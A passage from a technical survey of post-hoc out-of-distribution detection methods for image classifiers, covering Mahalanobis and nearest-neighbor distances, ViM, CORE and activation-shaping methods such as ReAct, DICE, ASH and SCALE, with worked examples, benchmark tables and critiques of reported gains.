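The inverse covariance gives more weight to deviations in directions where the training features vary little. Suppose two features vary independently, with variances 4 and 0.25, and the class mean is at the origin. The points (2, 0) and (0, 2) are both at Euclidean distance 2 from the mean, but their squared Mahalanobis distances are $2^2/4 = 1$ and $2^2/0.25 = 16$. The first point is one standard deviation from the mean and the second is four, so only the second looks unusual.

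The theoretical motivation for using Gaussians is that if the features of each class follow a Gaussian distribution with a covariance shared across classes, the probability of each class given the features has exactly the softmax form. But a softmax layer can take features with any distribution as input, so this argument makes Gaussian features plausible at most. As further support, Lee and colleagues matched the accuracy of the softmax by assigning each image to the class with the nearest mean in Mahalanobis distance.

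The full detector has two more parts. The first is a small change to the pixels, as in ODIN, in the direction that raises the score:

$$\tilde{x} = x + \varepsilon \, \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x S_{\text{Maha}}(x)\big)$$

The second part repeats the calculation at several layers of the network, each with its own means and covariance, and sums the layer scores with weights $\alpha_\ell$. The weights come from a logistic regression trained to tell ID images from anomalies.

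The means and covariances need only labeled ID images. The step size $\varepsilon$ and the weights $\alpha_\ell$ need negative examples as well. In their main experiments, Lee and colleagues set both using 1,000 ID images and 1,000 images of the same kind as the test anomalies, although they also tried adversarial images as a substitute. They reported what each part contributed for a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, with house numbers (SVHN) as anomalies and ID inputs as positives:

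| Score | Anomalies used to set it | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | None | 67.5% | 89.9% |
| ODIN | House numbers | 13.5% | 96.7% |
| Mahalanobis, last features only | None | 45.5% | 93.9% |
| With the pixel change | House numbers | 7.7% | 98.3% |
| With several layers | House numbers | 8.6% | 98.4% |
| With both | House numbers | 3.6% | 99.1% |

The plain distance did better than MSP but far worse than ODIN. The method beat ODIN only with the parts fitted on images of house numbers. As with ODIN's main results, the table does not show how much of the gain came from the tuning.

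In *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020) found that the Mahalanobis detector's performance can depend heavily on which anomalies are used to tune it. With a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100, the full detector's AUROC on Tiny ImageNet fell from 97.4% to 71.9% when it was tuned without that kind of anomaly.

### Which features the distance depends on

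Kamoi and Kobayashi set out to explain why the distance works at all, since they considered a covariance shared by all classes implausible. They rewrote it using the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix, which are perpendicular directions along which the features vary without correlation:

$$\big(h(x)-\mu\big)^\top \Sigma^{-1} \big(h(x)-\mu\big) = \sum_i \frac{y_i^2}{\lambda_i}$$

Here $y_i$ is the deviation along direction $i$, and $\lambda_i$ is the variance of the training features in that direction. A network's features may have little variance in hundreds of directions, and together these directions can dominate the sum.

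Kamoi and Kobayashi studied a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, which has 512 features. The nine directions with the most variance gave 94.1% classification accuracy, the same as all 512. The other 503 gave only 20.5%. For detecting house numbers, however, a distance restricted to those 503 directions had an AUROC of 93.9%, as good as the original score. The distance therefore detected house numbers mainly through directions that matter little for classification. Class labels also made little difference, since ignoring them and measuring the distance from one overall mean again gave 93.9%.

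The same low-variance directions can make detection harder when the anomalies resemble the training data. *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection* (Ren, Fort and colleagues, 2021) examined a CIFAR-100 classifier with CIFAR-10 images as anomalies. The anomalies were farther from the class means than in-distribution images along the 120 directions with the most variance. The two groups were about equally far from the means along the remaining directions, which contributed much of the total distance and obscured the difference.

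Their remedy, relative Mahalanobis distance, subtracts a background distance:

$$S_{\text{RMD}}(x) = -\min_c \big[\text{MD}_c(x) - \text{MD}_0(x)\big]$$

$\text{MD}_c$ is the squared distance to class $c$, and $\text{MD}_0$ is the squared distance to a single Gaussian fitted to all training features without labels. A direction in which every class has the same mean contributes almost equally to both distances, so its contributions nearly cancel. The method adds one mean and one covariance matrix and has no hyperparameters. In this experiment it raised AUROC from 75.0% to 81.1%.

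Subtracting $\text{MD}_0$ does not seem to hurt average performance on far-OOD inputs, even though Kamoi and Kobayashi had found this label-free distance sufficient for detecting house numbers. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues, 2026) lists OpenOOD results for four ResNets, and the relative distance has the higher far-OOD average on all four.

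The gain is largest where the plain distance is weak. With networks trained from scratch, Ren and colleagues improved on the plain distance by 1 to 16 points of AUROC, but improved on MSP by only 0.4 to 2.5 points. The largest gain was on DNA sequences from unfamiliar bacteria, where the plain distance had an AUROC of 53%, close to chance. That AUROC had reached 66% earlier in training, then fell while the network's accuracy was still rising.

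With a large vision transformer fine-tuned on CIFAR-100, the plain distance scored 94.4%, against 93.1% for the relative version. Ren and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning had removed most of the features that ID images and anomalies share, which left little to subtract. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (2025) adjusts the covariance instead. This raised the plain distance's average near-OOD AUROC across four tests from 68.8% to 79.8%, and it also improved the relative version.

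### Distance to the nearest training images

Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, did without the Gaussian clouds. They had tested the features of each class for normality, and the test rejected it at the 5% level. Their method keeps the training features themselves, scales each vector to length one, and measures the distance from the input to its $k$-th nearest neighbor:

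$$S_{k\text{NN}}(x) = -\big\lVert \hat h(x) - \hat h_{(k)} \big\rVert_2, \qquad \hat h(x) = \frac{h(x)}{\lVert h(x) \rVert_2}$$

Scaling the features to unit length is essential because familiar images tend to have longer feature vectors than anomalies. Suppose all training features have length 10. A familiar image whose features also have length 10, and have a cosine similarity of 0.4 with its $k$-th neighbor, is at a distance of $\sqrt{120} \approx 11.0$ from that neighbor. An anomaly with features of length 4 and a cosine similarity of 0.3 is at a distance of $\sqrt{92} \approx 9.6$, so it is wrongly scored as more familiar. After scaling, the distances are 1.10 for the familiar image and 1.18 for the anomaly, which is the correct order. On an ImageNet network, scaling lowered FPR95 by 61 percentage points.

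With an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier and ID inputs as positives, the nearest-neighbor score had an average FPR95 of 29.2%, compared with 37.9% for Mahalanobis distance and 38.0% for energy. The result on ImageNet was more mixed:

| ImageNet ResNet-50, FPR95 | iNaturalist | SUN | Places | Textures | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 55.7% | 59.3% | 64.9% | 53.7% | 58.4% |
| Mahalanobis | 97.0% | 98.5% | 98.4% | 55.8% | 87.4% |
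| Nearest neighbor | 59.8% | 68.9% | 78.2% | 10.9% | 54.7% |

The nearest-neighbor score beat energy on average only because of the textures set, and it was worse on the other three sets. By AUROC, its average was lower than energy's, at 84.4% against 86.2%. The paper's headline gain of 24.8 points was measured against a Mahalanobis detector, on a network trained with a contrastive loss, which pulls the features of images in the same class together.

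Sun and colleagues call the method OOD-agnostic because the threshold depends only on ID data. But $k$ is a hyperparameter, and a poor choice can make the score ineffective. They used a validation procedure from earlier work to choose $k$ from ten values between 1 and 5,000, selecting 50 for CIFAR-10, 200 for CIFAR-100 and 1,000 for ImageNet.

The main drawback is memory use. Storing a ResNet-50's 2,048 features for every image in the ImageNet training set takes roughly 10 gigabytes. Sun and colleagues found that a random 1% of the images, with $k$ reduced from 1,000 to 10, worked equally well on that network. This also cut the time per image, including the classifier, from 10.3 to 7.0 milliseconds, the same as for MSP.

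### ViM: the features outside the main subspace

A ResNet-50 reduces 2,048 features to 1,000 logits, so many changes to the features leave every logit the same. Wang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *ViM*, combined the logits with a measure of what they miss. The method has three steps:

1. Shift the origin of the feature space so that the offsets $b_k$ disappear from the logits. Then find the $D$ directions that account for most of the size of the training features. These span the principal subspace, and the residual $r(x)$ is the part of an input's features that lies outside it.
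2. Multiply the length of the residual by a constant $\alpha$, chosen so that the result has the same average over training images as the largest logit:

$$\alpha = \frac{\sum_i \max_k z_k(x_i)}{\sum_i \lVert r(x_i) \rVert}$$

3. Treat $\alpha \lVert r(x) \rVert$ as the logit of an additional class, "anomaly", and apply the softmax. The probability of that class measures how anomalous the input is.

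With the sign reversed, this gives the same ranking as

$$S_{\text{ViM}}(x) = \log \sum_k e^{z_k(x)} - \alpha \lVert r(x) \rVert$$

The ViM score is the energy score minus a penalty, the scaled residual, for features in unusual directions. If two inputs have an energy score of 10 and their scaled residuals are 4 and 9, their ViM scores are 6 and 1.

The two terms complement each other. The residual alone detects textures well but does worse on iNaturalist. Wang and colleagues attribute the weaker result to the residual's lack of information about individual classes, since telling unfamiliar plants and animals from those in ImageNet requires fine distinctions between classes. With BiT, a large convolutional network, ViM had an average AUROC of 90.9% on four anomaly sets, compared with 86.6% for the best earlier method. $\alpha$ is computed from training images, so $D$ is the remaining hyperparameter.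 ViM adds about as much computation as the last layer requires.

### CORE: the direction of the leftover features

Yang, Kim and Bahk (2026), in *CORE*, also add a feature-based term to energy, but theirs depends on the predicted class. They split the features into a part along the weight vector $w_{\hat y}$ of the predicted class and a remainder perpendicular to it:

$$h_\perp(x) = h(x) - \frac{h(x) \cdot w_{\hat y}}{\lVert w_{\hat y} \rVert^2}\, w_{\hat y}$$

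For each class $c$, they average $h_\perp$ over training images and keep only the direction of the average, $m_c$. The remainder of a familiar image should point roughly the same way as that of other images in its class. An anomaly may produce a high logit for the class while its remainder points elsewhere. The score adds the two signals:

$$S_{\text{CORE}}(x) = \frac{S_{\text{energy}}(x) - a_1}{s_1} + \frac{\cos\big(h_\perp(x),\, m_{\hat y}\big) - a_2}{s_2}$$

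Here $a_1, a_2$ and $s_1, s_2$ are the means and standard deviations of the two signals on ID training images. Dividing by the standard deviations keeps energy, which varies over a much wider range, from outweighing the cosine.

The remainder $h_\perp$ has no effect on the predicted class's logit, but it does affect the other logits, and through them the energy. Yang and colleagues therefore overstate the separation when they describe $h_\perp$ as everything the classifier discards and argue from this that the two signals fail almost independently. Perpendicular vectors can also be statistically related, and the measured correlation between the two signals on ID images ranged from 0.06 to 0.49 across five classifiers.

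The combination nevertheless helped on all five networks, two trained on CIFAR-100 and three on ImageNet, each tested with eight anomaly sets. The average AUROC was 80.6% for energy, 81.3% for the cosine and 84.9% for their sum. The best competitor, a Mahalanobis distance on features scaled to length one, reached 83.6%. On a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100, however, ComboOOD, which adds Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbor distances, reached 87.7% against CORE's 82.1%. Energy alone also did better than CORE on that network when the anomalies were CIFAR-10 images, at 79.2% against 77.4%.

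CORE weights its two signals equally and uses no anomalies for fitting. When Yang and colleagues varied the first signal's share of the total weight from 0.3 to 0.7, the average AUROC stayed between 84.1% and 84.9%, so tuning this share could not have produced much of the gain. About 13 training images per class were enough to estimate the directions for ImageNet.

They also measured the cost of several scores on an ImageNet ResNet-50, beyond the cost of running the classifier:

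| Score | Stored data | Time per image |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | None | Under 0.001 ms |
| Mahalanobis, last features only | 32 MB | About 0.01 ms |
| Nearest neighbor, 1% of training images | 105 MB | 0.34 ms |
| ViM | 8 MB | About 0.01 ms |
| CORE | 8 MB | Under 0.001 ms |

### Using several layers without fitting weights on anomalies

The 2018 Mahalanobis detector needed negative examples to set each layer's weight. Two methods from 2026 use several layers with fixed rules instead.

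Yahiaoui and colleagues enclose the training features in boxes, each spanning the smallest to the largest value of every monitored quantity over a group of training images. They monitor the penultimate features and, for each channel in the last one or two convolutional layers, the minimum, the maximum, and the share of image positions where the channel is positive. A single box around a whole class would contain a lot of empty space, so they first divide each class into clusters of images with similar activations.

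For class $k$ with clusters $C_k$, the simplest anomaly measure counts how many quantities $\phi_i(x)$ fall outside their intervals, using the box with the fewest violations:

$$A_k(x) = \min_{c \in C_k} \sum_i \mathbf{1}\big[\phi_i(x) \notin [L_{c,i}, U_{c,i}]\big]$$

Another version adds up how far outside the intervals the values lie. If a box covers 0.1 to 0.4 and 0.2 to 0.5, an input with values 0.5 and 0.6 has a count of 2 and a total distance of 0.2. In the version that did best overall, the score averages over classes, weighted by the classifier's probabilities:

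$$S_{\text{box}}(x) = -\sum_k p_k(x)\, A_k(x)$$

The number of clusters is the square root of the number of training images in the class, rounded down. A CIFAR-100 class with 500 images gets 22 boxes, one per cluster, so the method stores 44 numbers per monitored quantity instead of 500.

On far-OOD inputs for CIFAR-100, Yahiaoui and colleagues' score reached an AUROC of 88.7%, compared with 82.9% for relative Mahalanobis distance, the best earlier distance method in the comparison. They did not use the anomalies OpenOOD provides for tuning, but they compared layers, summaries and clustering methods on the CIFAR test anomalies, which could have influenced the design. However, their default monitors two convolutional layers, even though monitoring three would have given better far-OOD results on both CIFAR sets.

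Gul, Elmahallawy and colleagues (2026), in *Prototype Fusion*, compute a mean feature vector, or prototype, for every class at each of $L$ layers. The score is the average over layers of the highest cosine similarity to any prototype:

$$S_{\text{proto}}(x) = \frac{1}{L} \sum_{\ell} \max_c \cos\big(h_\ell(x),\, m_{\ell,c}\big)$$

They used the last three stages of the network. Equal weights did better than three alternatives that favored early, middle or late stages.

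*Prototype Fusion* reports a headline gain of 4.41 points of AUROC over NNGuide, a method that combines energy with nearest-neighbor similarity, on a RegNet trained on ImageNet. However, ReAct and LaREx both scored higher than *Prototype Fusion* in the same table. Some baselines also look too weak. Energy has an AUROC of 50.3%, which is chance level, on an ImageNet ResNet-50, whereas Sun and colleagues obtained 86.2% with the same architecture and the same four out-of-distribution datasets.

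In both methods, the additional layers seem to help mainly with far-OOD inputs. When Yahiaoui and colleagues added three convolutional layers to the penultimate features on CIFAR-100, far-OOD AUROC rose from 83.5% to 90.0%, while near-OOD AUROC fell from 79.6% to 77.1%. With a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100, *Prototype Fusion* reached 96.3% on house numbers, compared with 79.8% for MSP, but only 67.6% on CIFAR-10, compared with MSP's 75.7%. Earlier layers respond to edges, colors and textures, which near-OOD images share with the training data. Weighting the layers equally avoids the need for example anomalies to tune on, but the best choice of layers still depends on which anomalies the classifier encounters.

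### When anomalies are not far away

If the network gives an anomaly the same features as a familiar image, no score computed from those features can distinguish them. Ordinary training does not prevent this, as the example of the airplane and the cat-and-dog classifier showed. Held-out ID images can show how close familiar inputs lie to the training features, but not where anomalies will fall.

Results for an ImageNet ResNet-50 from Yang and colleagues show how much the distance assumption depends on the anomalies:

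| AUROC | Textures | iNaturalist | NINCO | SSB-hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 84.9% | 91.3% | 79.5% | 70.3% |
| Mahalanobis | 91.1% | 57.6% | 60.2% | 46.2% |
| Nearest neighbor | 92.8% | 84.1% | 60.2% | 49.3% |
| CORE | 95.4% | 95.2% | 82.5% | 67.6% |

Both distances beat energy on textures. On SSB-hard, the closest to ImageNet of the four sets, they were no better than chance, which means that the anomalies were about as near to the training features as ordinary ImageNet images were. Part of the weakness is due to a shortage of data. The distances were computed from only 1% of the training images, and using the full training set raised the nearest-neighbor average over all eight anomaly sets from 73.0% to 79.5%.

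The length of the feature vectors can also make the assumption fail. *Mahalanobis++* (2025) shows that on SwinV2-B, a transformer, inputs with short feature vectors get small Mahalanobis distances whether they are familiar or not, so the detector consistently accepts unfamiliar inputs with short vectors. Scaling all feature vectors to length one largely removes the problem. In the tests by Yang and colleagues, this scaling raised the Mahalanobis distance's average AUROC over the five classifiers from 74.5% to 83.6%, but with the ResNet-50 on SSB-hard it raised the AUROC only to 59.0%.

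The network's architecture also matters. Yang and colleagues found that the nearest-neighbor score had an average AUROC of 44.8% on a ViT-B/16 transformer trained on ImageNet when it used 1% of the training images. A value below 50% means that anomalies tended to be closer to the stored features than familiar images were. They attribute this to hubness, a tendency in high-dimensional spaces for a few points to become the nearest neighbors of many others. But AUROC was even lower with 10% of the images, at 37.0%, and rose to 77.8% with all of them, so an unsuitable $k$ may have contributed. Sun and colleagues got much better results with the same architecture, with an FPR95 of 7.3% on iNaturalist, compared with 17.6% for Mahalanobis distance.

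## Scores computed after clipping, pruning or rescaling activations

Some methods keep the energy score but edit the penultimate features, or the weights that turn them into logits, before computing it. Each number in the feature vector is called an activation and is the output of one unit of the network. The edits should lower the energy score of anomalies more than that of familiar images. They are needed only for detection, so the classifier can still take its label from the original values.

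### ReAct: a cap on every activation

Sun, Guo and Li (2021), in *ReAct*, compared the average activation of each unit in an ImageNet ResNet-50 on familiar images and on anomalies. For ImageNet photographs, the averages were nearly the same across units. For photographs of plants from iNaturalist they varied widely, and some units had very high values. A few such activations can produce a large logit even if the rest of the features look nothing like the class. ReAct therefore caps every activation at a level $c$ and computes the energy score from the capped values:

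$$\bar h_i(x) = \min\big(h_i(x),\, c\big), \qquad S_{\text{ReAct}}(x) = \log \sum_k e^{\,w_k \cdot \bar h(x) + b_k}$$

Suppose a network has three units and one class, with all weights equal to 1 and no offset. The energy score is then the sum of the activations. An anomaly with activations (0.5, 1.0, 6.0) scores 7.5 and a normal input with (1.2, 1.3, 1.4) scores 3.9, so the score wrongly ranks the anomaly as more familiar. Capping activations at 1.5 reduces the anomaly's last activation to 1.5 and its score to 3.0. The normal input has no activation above the cap, so it still scores 3.9 and now ranks as more familiar than the anomaly.

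The cap is a percentile $p$ of the activations on ID images, and $p$ is the hyperparameter. Sun and colleagues chose the 90th percentile using images of random noise as anomalies. They also reported how the choice affected the average over four real anomaly sets, with ID inputs as positives:

| Percentile $p$ | Cap $c$ | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | None | 58.4% | 86.2% |
| 99 | 2.25 | 44.6% | 90.5% |
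| 95 | 1.50 | 35.4% | 92.4% |
| 90 | 1.00 | 31.4% | 93.0% |
| 80 | 0.72 | 41.5% | 89.5% |
| 65 | 0.50 | 74.6% | 74.1% |

Capping activations at any percentile from the 80th to the 99th helps, but capping them at the 65th is worse than not capping them at all, because it also removes much of the signal from familiar images. ReAct's headline gain of 25 percentage points is measured against ODIN, the best earlier method in the paper's table.

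The gain was smaller on CIFAR. With a ResNet-18, ReAct lowered FPR95 from 35.6% to 32.9% on CIFAR-10 and from 71.9% to 59.6% on CIFAR-100.

### Why capping should help, and when

Sun and colleagues modeled activations on familiar images as a Gaussian with negative values set to zero. For anomalies, they used a skewed version of the same distribution, with a longer tail of high values. Under this model, capping activations lowers the average more for anomalies than for familiar images, and the difference grows with the skew and the spread. They assumed that activations on anomalies are skewed, and checked this on the four sets of anomalies in their ImageNet test.

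The next step of the argument, from activations to logits, is weaker. It requires each class's weights to have a positive sum. Sun and colleagues write that this can be assumed without loss of generality, since adding a constant to every weight leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. But this also adds the constant times the sum of the activations to every logit, which changes the energy score. The argument therefore does not cover the original network's energy score, although experiments show that capping often works with that score.

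Sun and colleagues suggest that batch normalization may cause the high activations. This layer subtracts each unit's average over the training data and divides by its standard deviation. Anomalies have different averages, so the same correction can leave some of their activations very high. When they used averages computed from a batch of anomalies instead, the spikes disappeared, and AUROC on iNaturalist reached 99.6%, compared with 96.2% for ReAct. A real detector could not do this, because it would have to know beforehand which images were anomalies. Batch normalization cannot be the only cause, because networks with two other kinds of normalization showed similar spikes. ReAct lowered FPR95 for these networks too, from 66.3% to 51.6% in one and from 50.3% to 26.8% in the other.

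### DICE: only the most important weights

Sun and Li (2021), in *DICE*, edited the last layer's weights instead of the activations. A unit contributes its activation times a weight to each class's logit. DICE averages this contribution over the ID training images:

$$v_{k,i} = w_{k,i} \cdot \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} h_i(x_n)$$

It then ranks every unit's contribution to every class in one list, keeps the weights with the largest contributions and sets the rest to zero. The energy score uses the remaining weights. The hyperparameter is the share of weights removed, which was 70% for ImageNet and 90% for CIFAR. Removing 70% of the about two million weights in the last layer of an ImageNet ResNet-50 leaves roughly 600,000.

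Suppose a class has weights (1.0, 0.2, 0.2), and its typical images have activations (4, 0.5, 0.5). The average contributions to the logit are then 4, 0.1 and 0.1. An anomaly with activations (1, 8, 9) gets a logit of 1 + 1.6 + 1.8 = 4.4, higher than the 4.2 of a typical image, only because of two units that normally contribute little. If pruning leaves only the first weight, the anomaly gets a logit of 1 and the typical image gets 4.

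Sun and Li explain DICE by its effect on variance. If the contributions to a logit are independent, its variance is the sum of theirs, so removing some of them makes the logits of anomalies less variable. Removing weights at random would also reduce this variance, but in their ImageNet experiment, random removal of 70% of the weights raised FPR95 from 58.4% to 76.3%, while DICE lowered it to 34.8%. The pruning needs to remove noise without also removing the difference between familiar images and anomalies. On CIFAR-100, DICE did not shrink the average gap between their largest logits, and at 90% removal the gap had grown from 6.7 to 7.9.

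Much of the gain seems to come from removing negative contributions. Removing the weights closest to zero lowered FPR95 only to 52.8%, and Sun and Li attribute the difference to large negative weights, which that rule keeps and DICE removes. Consistent with this, removing just the lowest-ranked 10% of weights, which include the most negative contributions, lowered FPR95 to 40.3%. FPR95 stayed between 34.6% and 34.8% when DICE removed between 30% and 70% of the weights, so DICE depends much less on the exact value of its hyperparameter than ReAct does. Removing 99% of the weights, however, raised FPR95 to 75.8%.

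On CIFAR-100 with a DenseNet, DICE had an average FPR95 of 49.7%, against 62.3% for ReAct and 68.5% for plain energy. On ImageNet, ReAct was slightly better than DICE, with an average FPR95 of 31.4% against 34.8%, and combining them lowered it to 27.3%.

### ASH: remove most activations and boost the rest

Djurisic, Bozanic and colleagues (2022), in *Extremely Simple Activation Shaping for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, proposed ASH, which sets most of an image's activations to zero. The threshold is the $p$-th percentile of that image's own activations, so the method needs no statistics from the training data. The three versions differ in what happens to the activations above the threshold:

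- ASH-P leaves them as they are.
- ASH-B gives them all the same value, chosen so that the total is the same as before the pruning.
- ASH-S multiplies them by $e^{r}$, where $r = Q/Q_p$. Here $Q$ is the sum of all the image's activations and $Q_p$ is the sum of those above the threshold.

The table gives FPR95 for an ImageNet ResNet-50, again with ID inputs as positives:

| Score | iNaturalist | SUN | Places | Textures | Average |
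|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 55.7% | 59.3% | 64.9% | 53.7% | 58.4% |
| ReAct | 20.4% | 24.2% | 33.9% | 47.3% | 31.4% |
| DICE | 25.6% | 35.2% | 46.5% | 31.7% | 34.8% |
| ASH-P, $p$ = 60 | 44.6% | 52.9% | 61.8% | 42.1% | 50.3% |
| ASH-B, $p$ = 65 | 14.2% | 22.1% | 33.5% | 21.2% | 22.7% |
| ASH-S, $p$ = 90 | 11.5% | 28.0% | 39.8% | 11.9% | 22.8% |

Pruning alone helped only a little. Most of the improvement came from the rescaling step that followed, and the choice of scaling factor mattered. When Djurisic and colleagues multiplied by $r$ instead of $e^{r}$, ASH-S had an average FPR95 of 36.7%.

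They suggested, without proof, that large networks may produce features with much redundant detail and that pruning could clean them up. In one experiment, they removed 65% of the activations and replaced the rest with random numbers between 0 and 10. FPR95 was still 45.4%, better than for plain energy. Knowing which units are most active must therefore provide much of the information, even without knowing how active they are.

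The only hyperparameter is $p$. The ASH-S result used $p$ = 90, which gave the lowest average FPR95 on these four test sets among the 14 values that Djurisic and colleagues tried. Using the best of these values probably adds little to the gain, since FPR95 was at most 26% for every value they tried from 85 to 95. The choice mattered more when the network changed. On VGG-16, an older convolutional network, ASH-S with $p$ = 90 had an FPR95 of 52.1%, close to the 54.3% of plain energy, while ASH-B with $p$ = 65 had 32.2%.

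### SCALE: boost without removing

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling for Training Time and Post-hoc Out-of-distribution Detection Enhancement*, set out to explain ASH-S and concluded that its pruning does harm. Their method, SCALE, computes the same factor but applies it to all activations:

$$S_{\text{SCALE}}(x) = \log \sum_k e^{\,w_k \cdot (e^{r} h(x)) + b_k}, \qquad r = \frac{Q}{Q_p}$$

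The factor $r$ measures how evenly an image's activations are spread. If a few large activations make up most of the total, $Q_p$ is close to $Q$ and $r$ is close to 1. If the total is spread over many units, $r$ is larger. The two inputs from the ReAct example show the effect, with the pruning threshold set so that only the largest activation lies above it:

| Score | Anomaly (0.5, 1.0, 6.0) | Normal input (1.2, 1.3, 1.4) |
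|---|---|---|
| Energy | 7.5 | 3.9 |
| ReAct, $c$ = 1.5 | 3.0 | 3.9 |
| ASH-P | 6.0 | 1.4 |
| ASH-S | 20.9 | 22.7 |
| SCALE | 26.2 | 63.2 |

The anomaly has $r$ = 7.5/6.0 = 1.25, and the normal input has $r$ = 3.9/1.4 ≈ 2.79. Pruning removes most of the normal input's score but little of the anomaly's. In ASH-S, scaling more than offsets this effect, and scaling works even better without pruning.

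Xu and colleagues proved a general version of this under two assumptions. The first is that the activations of both familiar images and anomalies follow Gaussian distributions with negative values set to zero. The second, which they supported with measured activations, is that the ratio of mean to standard deviation is higher for familiar images. Under these assumptions, familiar images have the larger $r$ for a suitable range of $p$, so scaling widens the gap and pruning narrows it. In their ImageNet experiments, AUROC fell steadily as they pruned more without scaling, whereas scaling alone improved it until $p$ reached about 85, the value they used.

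On the OpenOOD version of ImageNet, SCALE improved on ASH-S mainly for near-OOD inputs, where AUROC was 75.9% for energy, 77.4% for ReAct, 79.6% for ASH-S and 81.4% for SCALE. On far-OOD inputs, ASH-S and SCALE both had an AUROC of about 96.5%, compared with 89.5% for energy.

Xu and colleagues also say that SCALE cannot change the predicted class, because it multiplies all activations by the same factor. This is guaranteed only if the offsets $b_k$ are equal, since the offsets do not grow with the activations. In their ImageNet test, accuracy stayed at 76.18% with SCALE, while ASH-S lowered it to 75.51%.

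*Activation Subspaces for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) combines activation shaping with a distance-based component. Shaping alone did well on iNaturalist, SUN and Places but poorly on Textures, where the distance-based component made up for it. Together they lowered FPR95 by 4.9 points and raised AUROC by 1.0 point compared with SCALE.

### "Optimal" functions and what they assume

ReAct, ASH and SCALE are rules that researchers designed by hand after looking at activations. One can also ask which rule would be best. Suppose a function $g$ replaces each activation $z$ with $g(z)$. Let $p_{\text{in}}(z)$ be the probability density of activations on familiar images and $p_{\text{out}}(z)$ the density on anomalies. A good function should make the average activation of familiar images exceed that of anomalies by a wide margin, without distorting familiar images too much. One way to express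 this trade-off is to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{in}}\big[(g(z)-z)^2\big] - 2\lambda\,\big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{in}}[g(z)] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{out}}[g(z)]\big)$$

where $\lambda$ sets how much the margin counts. Setting the derivative to zero separately for each $z$ gives the solution:

$$g(z) = z + \lambda\left(1 - \frac{p_{\text{out}}(z)}{p_{\text{in}}(z)}\right)$$

The function lowers activation values that are more common among anomalies and raises those that are more common among familiar images. A value three times as common among anomalies as among familiar images falls by $2\lambda$, and a value half as common among anomalies rises by $0.5\lambda$.

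The formula lowers high activations when anomalies have too many of them, much as ReAct does, and raises them when anomalies have too few. No function is best for all anomalies, because the formula depends on $p_{\text{out}}$, which is unknown for anomalies that have not yet appeared.

*VRA* (2023), short for variational rectified activation, uses this optimization approach and approximates the result with a three-parameter function. The function sets activations below a lower limit to zero, reduces those above an upper limit to that limit, and adds a constant to those in between. This suits out-of-distribution inputs with unusually many very low and very high activations.

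*Towards Optimal Feature-Shaping Methods for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) treats the choice of anomalies as an explicit input to its optimization problem, which it solves with either a real anomaly dataset or samples from a Gaussian or uniform distribution. A solution based on real anomalies is fitted to that kind of anomaly. Artificial samples avoid this, but the solution is then optimal only to the extent that real anomalies resemble them.

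Functions with more parameters can follow the ideal curve more closely. Mondal et al. introduced the piecewise linear family (PLF) in 2025, whose functions consist of straight segments and have seven parameters. ReAct's function is a simpler piecewise linear function, with a slope of 1 up to the cap and 0 beyond it.

Extra parameters make tuning harder. Trying every combination of five values per parameter takes 5 runs for ReAct, 125 for VRA and 78,125 for PLF. With seven parameters, PLF can also fit peculiarities of the tuning anomalies that ReAct's single cap could not, and later anomalies may not share those peculiarities.

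### Catalyst: statistics from before the pooling step

In many convolutional networks, the last convolutional layer produces a small grid of values for each channel, and a pooling step averages each grid to give one penultimate feature. Hassan, Ngo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Catalyst* that this averaging discards useful information. For example, a channel with values 2, 2, 2 and 2 has the same mean as one with 0, 0, 0 and 8, but their maxima are 2 and 8.

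Catalyst computes one statistic $f_i(x)$ for each channel: the mean, the standard deviation or the maximum. It caps these values at a level $c$, adds them up and multiplies an existing score by the total:

$$\gamma(x) = \sum_i \min\big(f_i(x),\, c\big), \qquad S_{\text{Catalyst}}(x) = \gamma(x) \cdot S(x)$$

The base score $S$ can be the energy score, with or without ReAct. As in ReAct, the cap is a percentile of values on ID images. Hassan and colleagues chose it by using ID images with added noise as anomalies. They averaged FPR95, with ID inputs as positives, over six anomaly sets for CIFAR and four for ImageNet:

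| Score | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | ImageNet, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 35.5% | 70.2% | 57.5% |
| ReAct | 29.8% | 57.8% | 30.8% |
| ReAct and DICE | 19.7% | 48.2% | 25.4% |
| SCALE | 21.1% | 48.1% | 21.9% |
| Catalyst (mean) and ReAct | 19.9% | 41.9% | 17.0% |
| Catalyst (maximum) and ReAct | 13.2% | 34.7% | 17.6% |

The paper's headline reductions of 32.87%, 27.94% and 22.25% are relative to the best earlier method. On ImageNet, a drop from 21.9% to 17.0% is a relative reduction of 22%, or 4.9 percentage points.

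The maximum did much better than the mean on CIFAR, which supports the argument about pooling. The ImageNet result does not support it, because the best statistic there was the mean, which is the ordinary penultimate feature. The gain over SCALE on ImageNet therefore came from multiplying by the total of the capped activations, not from information that pooling had discarded. In the earlier three-unit example with a cap of 1.5, this total is 3.0 for the anomaly and 3.9 for the normal input. Multiplying the ReAct scores by these totals gives 9.0 and 15.2, which widens the gap.

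The best statistic also changed with the network, so it is another setting to choose. On ImageNet, the mean worked best for two ResNets, the maximum for MobileNet-v2 and the standard deviation for DenseNet-121, although the differences were small. Hassan and colleagues tested only convolutional networks, and they report marginal gains over SCALE in separating CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100, a near-OOD test.

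### Where scaling fails

SCALE assumes that the ratio between the mean and standard deviation of activations is higher for familiar images than for anomalies. Guglielmo and Masana tested this on the four main OpenOOD setups (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet-200 and ImageNet) and found the opposite in three of them. In those three, pruning separated anomalies from familiar images better than scaling did over a broad range of percentiles, whereas Xu and colleagues had found scaling better on ImageNet.

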